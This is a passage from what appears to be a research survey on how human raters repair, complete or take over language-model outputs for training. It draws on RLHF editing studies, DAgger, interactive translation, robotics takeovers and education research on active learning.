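Many early editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. In one case, the prompt was "Tourism marriage", and the answer explained destination weddings in eight numbered points. One rater commented that the point about "unique experiences" was generic and unnecessary. A good edit removed only that point, while a bad one also deleted the point about the local economy and added material on vendor prices and paperwork.

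Edits that ignored the comments shortened answers of about 1,700 characters by 122 characters on average. When editors redid the same answers and followed the comments, the answers grew by an average of 33 characters. Individual edits varied far more than these averages suggest. Wang and colleagues think editors shortened the answers because deleting text is easier than writing it, an imbalance that would mislead the editing model of Misra and colleagues.

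When Wang and colleagues at Nvidia inspected cases where editors disagreed with the comments, they found that the commenters were right much more often. They put this down to incentives, since editors have to fix any serious fault they admit to and commenters do not. Beck and colleagues similarly found that workers flagged fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the correct ones. The Nvidia evidence is less rigorous, because it comes from the researchers' own reading of a sample, and three commenters are likely to spot more faults than one editor regardless of incentives. Still, both results suggest that people can be less willing to find faults when they also have to fix them.

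Wang and colleagues trained one model to write comments and another to edit answers in response, and ran both on new answers. They did not use the repairs to train the model that wrote the answers. The editing model first learned to imitate the human edits, but it returned about 30% of answers unchanged even when the comments described clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that copies everything gets most words right. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged answers. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped copying answers unchanged.

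They tested which parts of the system mattered, starting from answers by Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks in the table run from 0 to 100 and use language models as judges. The lengths come from a separate set of prompts.

| Set-up | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) | Arena Hard (harder prompts) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained commenter and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
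| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Trained editor without comments or reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |
| Trained commenter, Nemotron as editor | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Nemotron in both roles | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that comments help on hard prompts but not on easy ones. The fairest test compares two editors trained on the same edits without reinforcement learning, one with comments and one without. The editor without comments scored 3 points higher on the easier prompts and 1.9 points lower on the harder ones. The margins of error on the harder benchmark are about ±1.5 points, so even the full system's improvement over the original answers is uncertain. The clearest finding is that almost any kind of editing helped on easy prompts.

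Human judges also compared the original model with a larger version of the system, which produced several answers and edits and picked the best. In 44 usable comparisons, they preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the rest about equal. A gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten. Training Nemotron to imitate the larger system's answers raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, so machine-edited outputs can also improve the model that wrote the drafts. Some of that gain came from selecting the best of several answers.

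### Learning the traces of editing

A separate reward model avoids likelihood displacement because it scores text instead of generating it. But repair pairs create another problem for it because the human-edited version always wins, whereas either output may win in a ranking. Any feature that distinguishes edited text from unedited text therefore predicts the label, whether or not it makes the text better.

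Suppose that raters who correct dates also tend to replace "constructed" with "built". The reward model can lower its loss by scoring "built" higher, which is much easier to learn than which dates are correct. Reinforcement learning would then produce paragraphs with plainer verbs but the same wrong years. Yu and colleagues argue that repair keeps out such irrelevant features, but this is true only if raters change nothing except the faults, and over-editing is common.

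The code edits in the Nvidia data show how strong these traces can be. Editors lengthened coding answers by an average of 782 characters, probably by adding comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases. Some of this surely helped, but a reward model trained to prefer the edited versions could simply learn that longer answers are better.

The pairs of good and bad edits partly solve this problem. People had edited both versions, so the reward model could not identify the better one from signs of human editing. The good edits were still about 155 characters longer on average, and the editing model's outputs grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters after reinforcement learning. The editing model may have learned to add length for its own sake, or it may just have stopped copying answers that needed additions. A more direct check would be to give the reward model edits that polish the prose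 but introduce an error, such as changing 1889 to 1899, and see whether it still scores the edited version higher.

### Whose judgement an edit expresses

When an editor and a commenter disagree, the developer has to decide whose view should count. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. Coyne discusses rankings and similar judgements, but the distinction matters at least as much for repair, because an editor decides both that something is wrong and what should replace it.

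The right role for a rater depends on what the rater is changing. A rater who corrects 1899 to 1889 provides evidence about a fact, so the developer should choose people who know the subject or can look it up, and can use agreement between them as a check. Coyne argues that designers should mostly decide tone, since nobody else has a strong claim to decide how their product speaks. An editor who makes a paragraph more formal should therefore follow the designers' taste rather than the editor's own. For offensive language, the rater should report the community's standards. For politically contested questions, such as whether a model should take a position at all, Coyne favours giving a representative group real authority. Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority would make that group less representative.

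By these standards, the Nvidia editors had very little independence. The researchers called an edit bad if it departed from the comments, so the editor's task was to carry out someone else's judgement. Keeping only the comments that agreed most makes sense for factual errors, where an outlier has probably made a mistake, but less sense for questions on which reasonable people differ. The users that Misra and colleagues have in mind, such as someone rewriting their own email, are the best judges of what their text should say, but their edits are poor evidence of what anyone else would want.

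Repair also makes it harder to combine several people's views, because a developer can count votes between two answers but can't average two rewritten paragraphs. If one person repairs an answer about a disputed election, the model learns that person's wording as well as their verdict. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has that kind of authority. In Nvidia's arrangement, several people comment before one person edits, so the developer can at least combine their judgements first.

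Repairs make it easier to tell apart different kinds of judgement, which Coyne recommends collecting separately, with different raters and instructions for each. A ranking combines accuracy, tone and politics into one verdict, while a repair records each change, so a developer can ask raters to label their edits as factual or stylistic. The developer can then train on a corrected year, for example, without also adopting the rater's preference for "exhibition" over "fair".

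## Asking raters to complete an unfinished output

In a completion task, the rater may write everything after a cut-off point, fill a gap in the middle, or take over from the model at its first mistake. The table shows one round of each variant for the Eiffel Tower paragraph.

| Variant | What the rater sees | What the rater writes | The training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a prefix | The request and the first two sentences | The last two sentences, with the right year | Request and first two sentences → the rater's ending |
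| Filling a gap | The whole paragraph with the year blanked out | "1889" | Text around the gap → "1889" |
| Taking over | The paragraph as the model writes it, until "1899" appears and the rater stops it | "1889", then as much of the rest as they like | Request and text before "1899" → the rater's words |

The developer can then train the model $\pi$ to imitate only the rater's words, by maximising

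$$\sum_{t \in H} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th word and $H$ is the set of positions that the rater filled. The model's own words still serve as context, but training doesn't make the model more likely to write them again.

Gap filling fits this formula less well, because an ordinary language model predicts each word from the text before it and can't use the text after it. *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024) reports that even strong translation models seemed to struggle with words between two segments that a user had already approved. Someone also has to choose the gap, because a program that blanks out words at random will mostly remove words that were already right.

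Taking over an unfinished output is similar to repairing a finished one, but the rater steps in before the model writes anything that depends on the mistake. The rater can also type just the correction, such as "1889", then let the model continue and watch for the next error.

### Interactive translation

Translators have worked this way since the 1990s, in what researchers call interactive translation. The program proposes a translation, the translator changes a word, and the program rewrites everything after it to fit. *IMTLab* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the program began a sentence with "The greatest advantage of VR works", but the user wanted "The biggest advantage for VR works". A user going from left to right replaces "greatest" with "biggest" and deletes the rest, and the program writes a new ending. They repeat this until the sentence is right.

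In *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) compared this method with post-editing. They paid 16 professional translators for French–English and 16 for English–German $0.085 per word to translate about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text. Each translator used both methods, on different sentences. In post-editing, the machine translation filled the text box from the start. In the interactive method, it appeared in grey and updated as the translator typed, with a menu of suggestions for the next phrase. Six other professionals then ranked the translations.

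| Measure | French–English, post-editing | French–English, interactive | English–German, post-editing | English–German, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per sentence | 46.0 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 63.3 |
| Estimated chance of winning a quality comparison | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Edits to the original machine translation, per 100 words | 23.5 | 24.1 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

Interactive translation took about a fifth longer and produced better translations in only one language pair. The extra time could explain that improvement. All the translators had used post-editing before, but none had used the interactive tool, and many said they could have matched their usual speed with more practice. The interactive condition also mixed completion with post-editing, because translators could see the whole suggested translation and insert it with one key.

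Green and colleagues then adjusted the translation system using the translators' versions of the first three sentences on each screen, and tested it on the last two. They counted the edits per 100 words needed to turn the system's new output into the translators' versions. For English–German, interactive data reduced the count from 44.05 to 42.35, and post-edited data reduced it from 41.05 to 40.34. The researchers concluded that the system learned more from interactive work.

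However, nearly all of that advantage came from the activity logs, which recorded how the program had matched source words to the translation that the user accepted. Without the logs, the interactive corrections lowered the count by only 0.06, compared with 0.71 for post-editing. The researchers acknowledge that a separate tool could recover much of the same information from post-edited text. In French–English, the interactive corrections lowered the count by 1.32 without the logs and 1.88 with them, but the paper doesn't give post-editing figures for that pair. Each kind of data also had its own test set. The experiment is therefore good evidence for logging what raters do as they work, but weak evidence that models learn more from completed texts than from repaired ones.

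Neural translation models later made the suggestions much better because they can use the translator's words directly as context for predicting the next word. Knowles and Koehn (2016) found in *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction* that a neural system predicted the next word correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for an older system whose full translations were equally good. At those rates, a translator would have to supply about 38 words in every 100 instead of 57.

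This may have removed the speed penalty. *Synslator* (2023) reports that, over three weeks and 213,976 words, experienced Chinese–English translators using interactive features were 13% more efficient than a separate group who post-edited. But only ten translators took part across both groups, so a few fast workers could have produced the difference.

Huang and colleagues compared continuing from a prefix with gap filling, in simulations and with real users. Here the roles are reversed, and the program fills the gaps that the person leaves. Continuing from a prefix needed the fewest keystrokes. The best gap-filling system came close, needed fewer rounds and responded faster. But keystroke counts leave out the time people spend reading a new ending after every change, which could easily be most of the work. The simulated users also accepted only an exact match with a reference translation,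 so they would replace a correct word like "greatest" if the reference used a different one.

### Showing the model what to do after its own mistakes

Takeovers have a further advantage when a model acts in many steps. Full demonstrations mostly cover situations that a competent person gets into. A coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code) may open the wrong file and end up in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and the errors compound. A person who takes over at that point shows it how to recover.

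Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model performs the task and records every state it reaches, meaning everything it can observe at each step.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
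4. The developer adds these answers to the existing data, retrains the model on all of it, and returns to step 2.

Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If a model trained by plain imitation departs from the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert reaches, then

$$J(\text{imitation}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

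The square appears because the model can go wrong at any of $T$ steps, and each error can spoil up to $T$ further steps. After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the trained models satisfies

$$J(\text{DAgger}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that a single model could achieve across the states reached in all rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$.

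With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound for plain imitation allows an extra cost of 25, half the maximum possible. With the same error rate and $u = 2$, the bound for DAgger allows an extra cost of 1 plus the constant. Both figures are worst cases, and $\epsilon_N$ may well be higher than $\epsilon$, because the model reaches messier states than the expert does. DAgger's advantage also disappears when mistakes are irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even an expert can't rescue the task, and $u$ can be as large as $T$.

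Step 3 is awkward for people because they would have to say what they would do at hundreds of moments without controlling what happens next. Robotics researchers often let the operator watch the robot and take over instead. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), the operator presses a trigger to override the robot. The system saves the correction and its observations from just before the takeover, so the training data include the lead-up to the problem.

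### How well people take over

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compared takeovers to additional demonstrations on seven tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel and packing a box. They started with 30 demonstrations per task and tested each model 25 times per task.

| Data added to the 30 demonstrations | Average success | Extra control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | None |
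| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds of takeovers, with a person deciding when | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds of takeovers, with software deciding when | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Takeovers timed by a person beat the additional demonstrations by 16 to 32 percentage points on four tasks and lost by 4 to 8 points on the other three, a difference of only one or two test runs per task. Much of the benefit came from retraining the model and correcting its new mistakes, since these takeovers had reached only 45.7% after one round. The times cover only the periods when the operator controlled the robot in successful runs. They leave out the time spent watching it, which a developer would also have to pay for. Tang and Zhi suggest that the software did better partly because people kept control after the robot had recovered, which added examples of things it could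 already do.

People's corrections can also be poor. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot. When they took over, their actions led to routes that were on average 3.16 times as long as the best available one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. People who take over start from awkward positions that demonstrators rarely face, so the gap may reflect harder situations as well as worse control. The result may also not apply to simple text tasks, since typing a date is much easier than steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse.

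The timing of takeovers is more relevant to text. Participants tended to step in after progress had stalled, rather than at the first bad action. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the error is exactly where the person took over, or that everything before that point was fine.

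### Takeovers of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly uses a stronger model as the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a weaker coding agent start on a software bug and switched to a stronger one at a random step. They kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on an equal mix of about 1,900 such runs and full expert runs solved 23 more problems than when trained on 2,000 full expert runs.

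*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single handover with random switching between the two models at every turn. The stronger model labelled every state in both set-ups. Models trained with random switching solved 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points more of the same benchmark than models trained with the best existing method tested, while a single handover did about as well as that method. Labelling every state is affordable when a model does it, but would cost far more if people did.

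In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks. Users took over to correct mistakes, to deal with menus the agent couldn't handle, and to express preferences they had left out of their instructions, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some almost never took over. A takeover therefore doesn't always mean the agent made an error, and the absence of one is weak evidence of approval. The researchers used the data to predict when users would intervene, not to train the agent to imitate them.

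### What completion leaves out

A rater who continues a paragraph doesn't indicate whether its beginning is good. Treating the beginning as approved can reduce how much a model gains from training. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained their 32-billion-parameter model on the weaker agent's steps, its success rate fell from 40% to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% before this training. The same change made no difference to a 7-billion-parameter model. Leaving the beginning out of the training target avoids this problem, but developers who want a judgment of it still have to ask for one. *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019) describes a system in which simulated users could mark words to keep, delete or replace, which adds approval and rejection to the correction.

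Completion also produces no example of what to avoid, unless the developer keeps the ending the model would have written. The two endings then form a preference pair with the same prefix. Another rater should check that the human ending is better. In the robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. *ROVE* (2026), which treats takeover data as mixed in quality, mentions earlier robotics work that used human-assisted runs for preference-style training. None of the studies cited here compares completion with ranking as a way to train a reward model, so it is unclear which would make better use of raters' time.

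Some robotics methods penalize the robot's actions leading up to a human takeover. This is risky if people step in late or for reasons other than an error. Rewarding the person's actions creates a different problem. Reinforcement learning passes credit back to earlier steps, so it also assigns value to the steps that made the takeover necessary. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this in a simple navigation task, where the learner got stuck. They fixed it by keeping two estimates of future reward, which stopped the bonus for human actions from spreading to earlier steps.

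Finally, anchoring may pull the rater towards errors in the prefix. Suppose the prefix includes "It opened in 1899", the date is wrong, and the rater is told only to continue. The rater may write an ending that fits the wrong date, and the model then learns to build on such mistakes. A developer could have someone mark the first error and cut the text there. A simpler solution is to let raters edit the prefix, so that one who notices the wrong date only at the last sentence can delete everything from "1899" onwards and continue from there.

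## What education research found about active learning

The main evidence for active learning comes from university courses. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared ordinary lectures with classes where students did something else for at least some of the time. In 158 comparisons of test scores, students in active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on average. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a lectured class to its 68th percentile. In 67 comparisons of failure rates, 21.8% of students in active classes failed or withdrew, compared with 33.8% in lectures.

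The average result for test scores is solid. The 16 comparisons with random assignment or a crossover design gave an effect of 0.51, close to the effect in the other comparisons. Freeman and colleagues also excluded studies in which one group had over 30 minutes more class time per week, so extra teaching can't explain much of the gain. The evidence on failure rates is weaker because those studies lacked random assignment. The instructors who used active methods had also volunteered, and reluctant ones might get smaller gains.

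The larger problem with applying this result to raters is that the definition of active learning was so broad. It covered any "activities and/or discussion in class", from courses with no lectures to lectures with a few questions that students answered by pressing a button on a handset. By that standard, a rater who picks the better of two Eiffel Tower paragraphs is already active. Freeman and colleagues didn't have the data to compare types of activity, so their analysis can't show whether producing an answer teaches more than choosing one.

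Narrower studies don't settle this either. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, a meta-analysis of one well-defined method in which teams work through structured questions, reports nearly the same failure rates as Freeman and colleagues but a smaller effect on achievement, 0.29. In biology courses, *Evidence-based teaching practices correlate with increased exam performance in biology* links higher exam scores to small-group work, calling on students at random, discussing alternative answers, and the total time students spent engaged with the material. These are correlations, and none of the four practices isolates the effect of producing an answer.

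### Learning more but feeling it less

Deslauriers et al. (2019) ran a more controlled comparison in physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split a class into two groups for one session and gave both the same handout of about six problems. In the active group, students worked on each problem together for about five minutes, and then the teacher explained the solution for another five. In the other group, the teacher spent all ten minutes on a smooth explanation. The groups swapped methods for the next session, and the researchers repeated the experiment a semester later. Almost 150 students took part in total, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don’t know when they’re learning*.

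Students scored higher on a 12-question test after the active sessions but felt they had learned less. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* suggests that students mistake the ease of following a fluent explanation for learning. They may also take their own struggle with a problem as a sign that they are learning badly.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much students feel they learn from active learning. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity agreed they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, felt they learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest advanced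 students may be better at judging their own learning.

People's reports about which task helped them are therefore weak evidence. The translators made a similar misjudgement when they mostly said the highlights hadn't helped, even though they fixed more planted errors with them.

The Harvard experiment tested feedback as well as effort. Students in the active group attempted each problem and then heard the right answer within minutes, with an explanation of what they had found difficult. A rater who types the wrong year into a paragraph usually gets no correction.

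### Why producing an answer might help

One proposed mechanism is the generation effect, in which people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had some people read pairs such as "rapid–fast", while others saw "rapid–f" and had to come up with the synonym. In all five experiments, people remembered words they had generated better than words they had read. A 2007 meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues put the average effect at 0.40 standard deviations across 86 studies.

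However, when Slamecka and Graf tested recognition, the benefit didn't extend beyond the word people had produced to the word printed beside it. A rater who replaces 1899 with 1889 may therefore remember the right year better, but this result gives no reason to expect the rater to read the rest of the paragraph more closely.

Retrieval practice is a related mechanism, in which recalling something from memory makes it easier to recall later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. The table shows how much of the passage they recalled on a final test.

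| Delay before the final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 81% | 75% |
| Two days | 54% | 68% |
| One week | 42% | 56% |

Recall practice slowed forgetting, but rereading gave better results after five minutes. A rater usually needs to remember a paragraph's content for only a few minutes, so the long-term advantage of recall practice may help little with that paragraph.

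Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) tested whether making a judgement has the same benefit. Participants read texts and judged how well they had learned them. In most cases, they understood the texts no better than people who had only read them. When the researchers told participants to recall the material before judging their learning, comprehension improved a lot. The researchers concluded that people don't spontaneously recall the relevant information when they make such judgements.

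This evidence is among the most relevant to approval tasks because it suggests that asking people for a verdict doesn't by itself make them recall what they know. It is still indirect, because the participants judged their own learning, whereas a rater judges whether someone else's text is right.

The third account is a ranking of activities. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, sorted what students do into four types:

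- **Passive:** they listen or read and do nothing else.
- **Active:** they handle the material without adding to it, for example by underlining a sentence.
- **Constructive:** they produce something that goes beyond the material, such as an explanation in their own words.
- **Interactive:** they do constructive work in a dialogue with someone else.

Chi and Wylie predicted that learning increases with each step from passive to interactive. They use "active" more narrowly than the rest of the literature does. In their ranking, marking an error would be active, like underlining, and repairing it would be constructive if the rater had to work out the correction.

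Menekse and colleagues (2013) tested the ranking with 120 engineering students studying materials science. Some read a text aloud, some highlighted it, some interpreted graphs and figures on their own, and some did so with a partner. Scores rose in the predicted order. But the students who interpreted graphs had different study materials from those who read the text, so the type of activity may not explain the whole difference.

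Thurn and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, object that visible behaviour is a poor guide to thinking. A student may work through an argument while sitting still, or write a summary by copying phrases. Students can also pretend to engage, which *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* describes as a significant and unrecognised problem in classes built around active tasks. A rater could similarly change a few words in a paragraph to look busy.

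### Exercises that resemble rater tasks

In completion problems, students finish a partial solution. Van Merriënboer (1990) compared two groups of high-school students, each with 28 or 29 members, in a ten-lesson programming course. One group completed and modified existing programs, while the other wrote programs from scratch. The completion group was later better at constructing programs.

Paas (1992) compared three ways of teaching basic statistics to 42 technical-school students. One group solved problems from scratch, another completed partial solutions, and a third studied full solutions before solving similar problems. Students who had completed or studied solutions did better on later problems than those who had worked from scratch, and reported less mental effort.

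*Multi-Institutional Multi-National Studies of Parsons Problems* (Ericson, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual explanation, cognitive load theory. Working memory can hold only a little at a time, and a novice who uses all of it to search for a solution has none left to learn the general method. A partial solution narrows the search, which leaves some working memory free for learning.

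Both experiments were small, and the students received correct partial solutions, whereas a model's unfinished paragraph may contain errors. So although completion exercises helped students learn, the experiments provide little evidence about whether people notice errors in the part they are given.

Erroneous examples come closer to repair because students have to find and fix mistakes. Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle-school students practise decimals. Some identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, while others solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The groups scored about the same on an immediate test. A week later, the students who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher and were better at judging whether their own test answers were right, by 0.49 standard deviations. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) found the same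 delayed advantage with 390 students.

This is the most encouraging result for repair, but the students, unlike raters, knew that each example contained a mistake. They never had to decide whether to look for one. They also had to explain the error, which may have mattered more than typing the correction.

Prior knowledge matters too. Große and Renkl (2007) gave students either correct solutions to probability problems or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture helped students with good prior knowledge apply what they had learned to unfamiliar problems. Students with little prior knowledge did better with correct solutions alone, which may have been because they couldn't tell what was wrong in the incorrect ones.

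### Arranging, fixing and writing code

*Solving Parsons Problems Versus Fixing and Writing Code* (Ericson, Margulieux and Rick, 2017) made the most direct comparison between exercises that differ in how much students must produce. A Parsons problem gives students the lines of a working program in scrambled order, often with some wrong lines to discard. Undergraduates in the study practised by solving Parsons problems, fixing code with errors, or writing the equivalent code.

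Arranging code took significantly less time than fixing or writing it, and there was no significant difference in learning, either straight after practice or a week later. Students who wrote no code therefore seem to have learned about as much as those who wrote all of it. If producing more text reliably led to more learning, the students who fixed or wrote code should have learned more.

Later work mostly supports the finding that arranging given pieces of code saves time. Ericson, Denny and colleagues (2022), in *Parsons Problems and Beyond*, reviewed 141 papers and found several experiments in which arranging was faster than writing code or assembling a program from blocks. In one experiment with block-based programs, it saved nearly half the time. In a pilot study with adults, Bender, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also found more efficient learning with no loss on new tasks, as reported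 in *Integrating Parsons puzzles within Scratch enables efficient computational thinking learning*.

The evidence for equal learning is weaker than the evidence for speed because a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality. The median study in the 2022 review had 102 participants. If researchers split 102 people evenly between two exercises and compare only their final scores, the margin of error is about ±0.39 standard deviations. Such a study could easily miss a difference nearly as large as the effect Freeman and colleagues found. Pre-tests reduce this margin, but Ericson and colleagues still called for large replications in 2022. In their 2023 follow-up, they ran experiments across several countries and found that arranging code can help students learn common algorithms, such as swapping two values.

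The time saving also depends on whether the supplied code matches the student's own approach. Haynes and Ericson (2021) found that arranging code was not significantly faster than writing it when the solution differed from the one students usually wrote. In the same study, 30% of undergraduates said they would rather write the code themselves. Similarly, a rater could take as long to understand and repair an answer that uses an unfamiliar approach as to write a new one.

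Researchers disagree about whether the wrong lines, called distractors, are worth including. *Distractors in parsons problems decrease learning efficiency for young novice programmers* reports that distractors lowered students' success at completing the puzzles by 26% and increased mental load and time, without improving performance on new tasks. In 2023 experiments, by contrast, Ericson and colleagues found evidence that distractors help students learn to recognise, fix and avoid common errors. The two results are compatible if students get better at spotting the particular errors they practise on but not at programming in general. That narrower skill could still be useful to a rater who has to find errors.

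### When reading a solution beats producing one

A large body of research on worked examples suggests that producing an answer is not always better than studying one. A worked example shows every step of a solution, and students only have to study it. In mathematics, Barbieri and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies of worked examples and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, nearly identical to the benefit Freeman and colleagues found for active classes.

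Two other results from that meta-analysis fit poorly with the theories above. Correct examples had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of both, which is a reason for caution about the findings on erroneous examples. Examples with prompts to explain the steps also had smaller effects than examples without them, although Chi and Wylie rank explaining as constructive, so the prompts should have increased learning. These are comparisons between studies that may have differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the prompts.

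Worked examples mainly help novices. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples*, Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) followed trade apprentices learning to work with relay circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more from studying examples. As they gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and solving problems eventually became more effective. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. A common explanation is that experts already know the steps, so reading them adds work without adding information.

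The type of material also matters. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) found that students learned simple, separate facts better by generating them, but learned procedures with many connected steps better from worked examples. This helps reconcile the results from mathematics with the generation effect, which researchers mostly studied with word lists.

Research on both worked examples and active classes supports mixing study with practice, and the best mixture depends on what the student already knows. Good active teaching usually includes explanations, as the Harvard physics classes did, and studies of worked examples often have students solve a similar problem after each example. The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than their similar effect sizes might suggest.

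### Later learning and present work

Nearly all of these studies measure what students can do after the exercise, whereas a developer who pays for a repair mainly wants the repair itself to be right. These outcomes can differ. In *Parsons Problems to Scaffold Code Writing*, Hou, Ericson and Wang studied 89 undergraduates who were practising writing code, some of whom could open a matching Parsons problem when they got stuck. Those students performed better and worked more efficiently during practice, but scored the same as the others on the test afterwards. That is a disappointing result for a teacher, but it would be a good one for a developer who wanted working code.

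Finishing an exercise also doesn't prove that the person understood it. Ericson notes in *Using LLMs to Generate Personalized Assignments and Explanations* that some students solve Parsons problems, especially ones that adapt to their level, without understanding the solution. The program they hand in is correct because the exercise supplied its lines, but model outputs aren't guaranteed to be correct.

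Education researchers use the term "desirable difficulty" for something that makes students perform worse during practice but better later. For example, students who recalled a passage did worse after five minutes than students who reread it, but better after a week. For a developer, worse performance during practice means worse labels. The developer benefits later only if the same rater goes on to label many similar outputs and what they have learned helps them find errors there.

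Few of the experiments counted how many unannounced errors people noticed while they worked, which is the measure that matters most for feedback. The erroneous-example studies came closest, but their students knew from the instructions that there were errors to find. A test score from a week later can't show whether having to write a correction makes someone more likely to notice the wrong year in the Eiffel Tower paragraph while working on it.

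## Which active-learning findings hold for crowdworkers

Active learning is useful for the labels raters are producing now only if the task makes them think harder about the output, the extra thought improves their judgement, and the improvement is worth the time. Raters could also learn from early items and label later ones better. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas on crowdworkers, but mostly with web searches, product reviews and nutrition questions, not model outputs.

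### Five ways to prepare workers for a hard search

In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016), Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer questions that usually took several web searches. They assigned 1,872 workers in turn to five groups, four of which did two training items before the five test questions.

| Training | Accuracy on test questions | Minutes per test question | Workers who finished at least one test question | Training cost per worker |
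|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 8.3 | 53% | $0 |
| Solving two extra questions | 54% | 6.7 | 25% | $2.43 |
| Solving two questions, then seeing an expert's solution to each | 51% | 6.7 | 26% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 9.6 | 52% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 9.5 | 44% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions was the cheapest form of training and led to the highest accuracy. The comparison with untrained workers is fairly reliable because about half of each group reached the test. Only a quarter of the workers who had to solve extra questions reached it, and they were probably more committed than average. Their small advantage over untrained workers may therefore come from dropout rather than the training.

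This fits the research on worked examples and is evidence against the idea that producing an answer always teaches more than reading one. It is more surprising that workers did so poorly after solving a question and then seeing an expert's solution, since the Harvard physics students learned in much the same way. When these workers got a test question wrong, they were the least likely to have stopped at an intermediate answer, a mistake that an expert's solution would expose. They scored higher than any other group (84%) on one question where that mistake was common, but only 26% on the one question without an obvious intermediate answer, well below the untrained workers' 43%.

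Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked only for their own mistakes and didn't study the expert's method. The workers could skip the solution, whereas those in the reading group had to wait 30 seconds before moving on. The Harvard students had a teacher explaining each solution. Practice followed by an explanation may work only if people pay attention to the explanation.

### Learning by checking other people's work

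Checking solutions is the closest of the five conditions to a rater's job. In an earlier study, *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014), workers who reviewed other people's work did better afterwards than workers who did more tasks. Reviewers who worked in interactive teams improved most, according to *Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016). The tasks were subjective, such as brainstorming, so the result doesn't show that reviewers became better at getting facts right.

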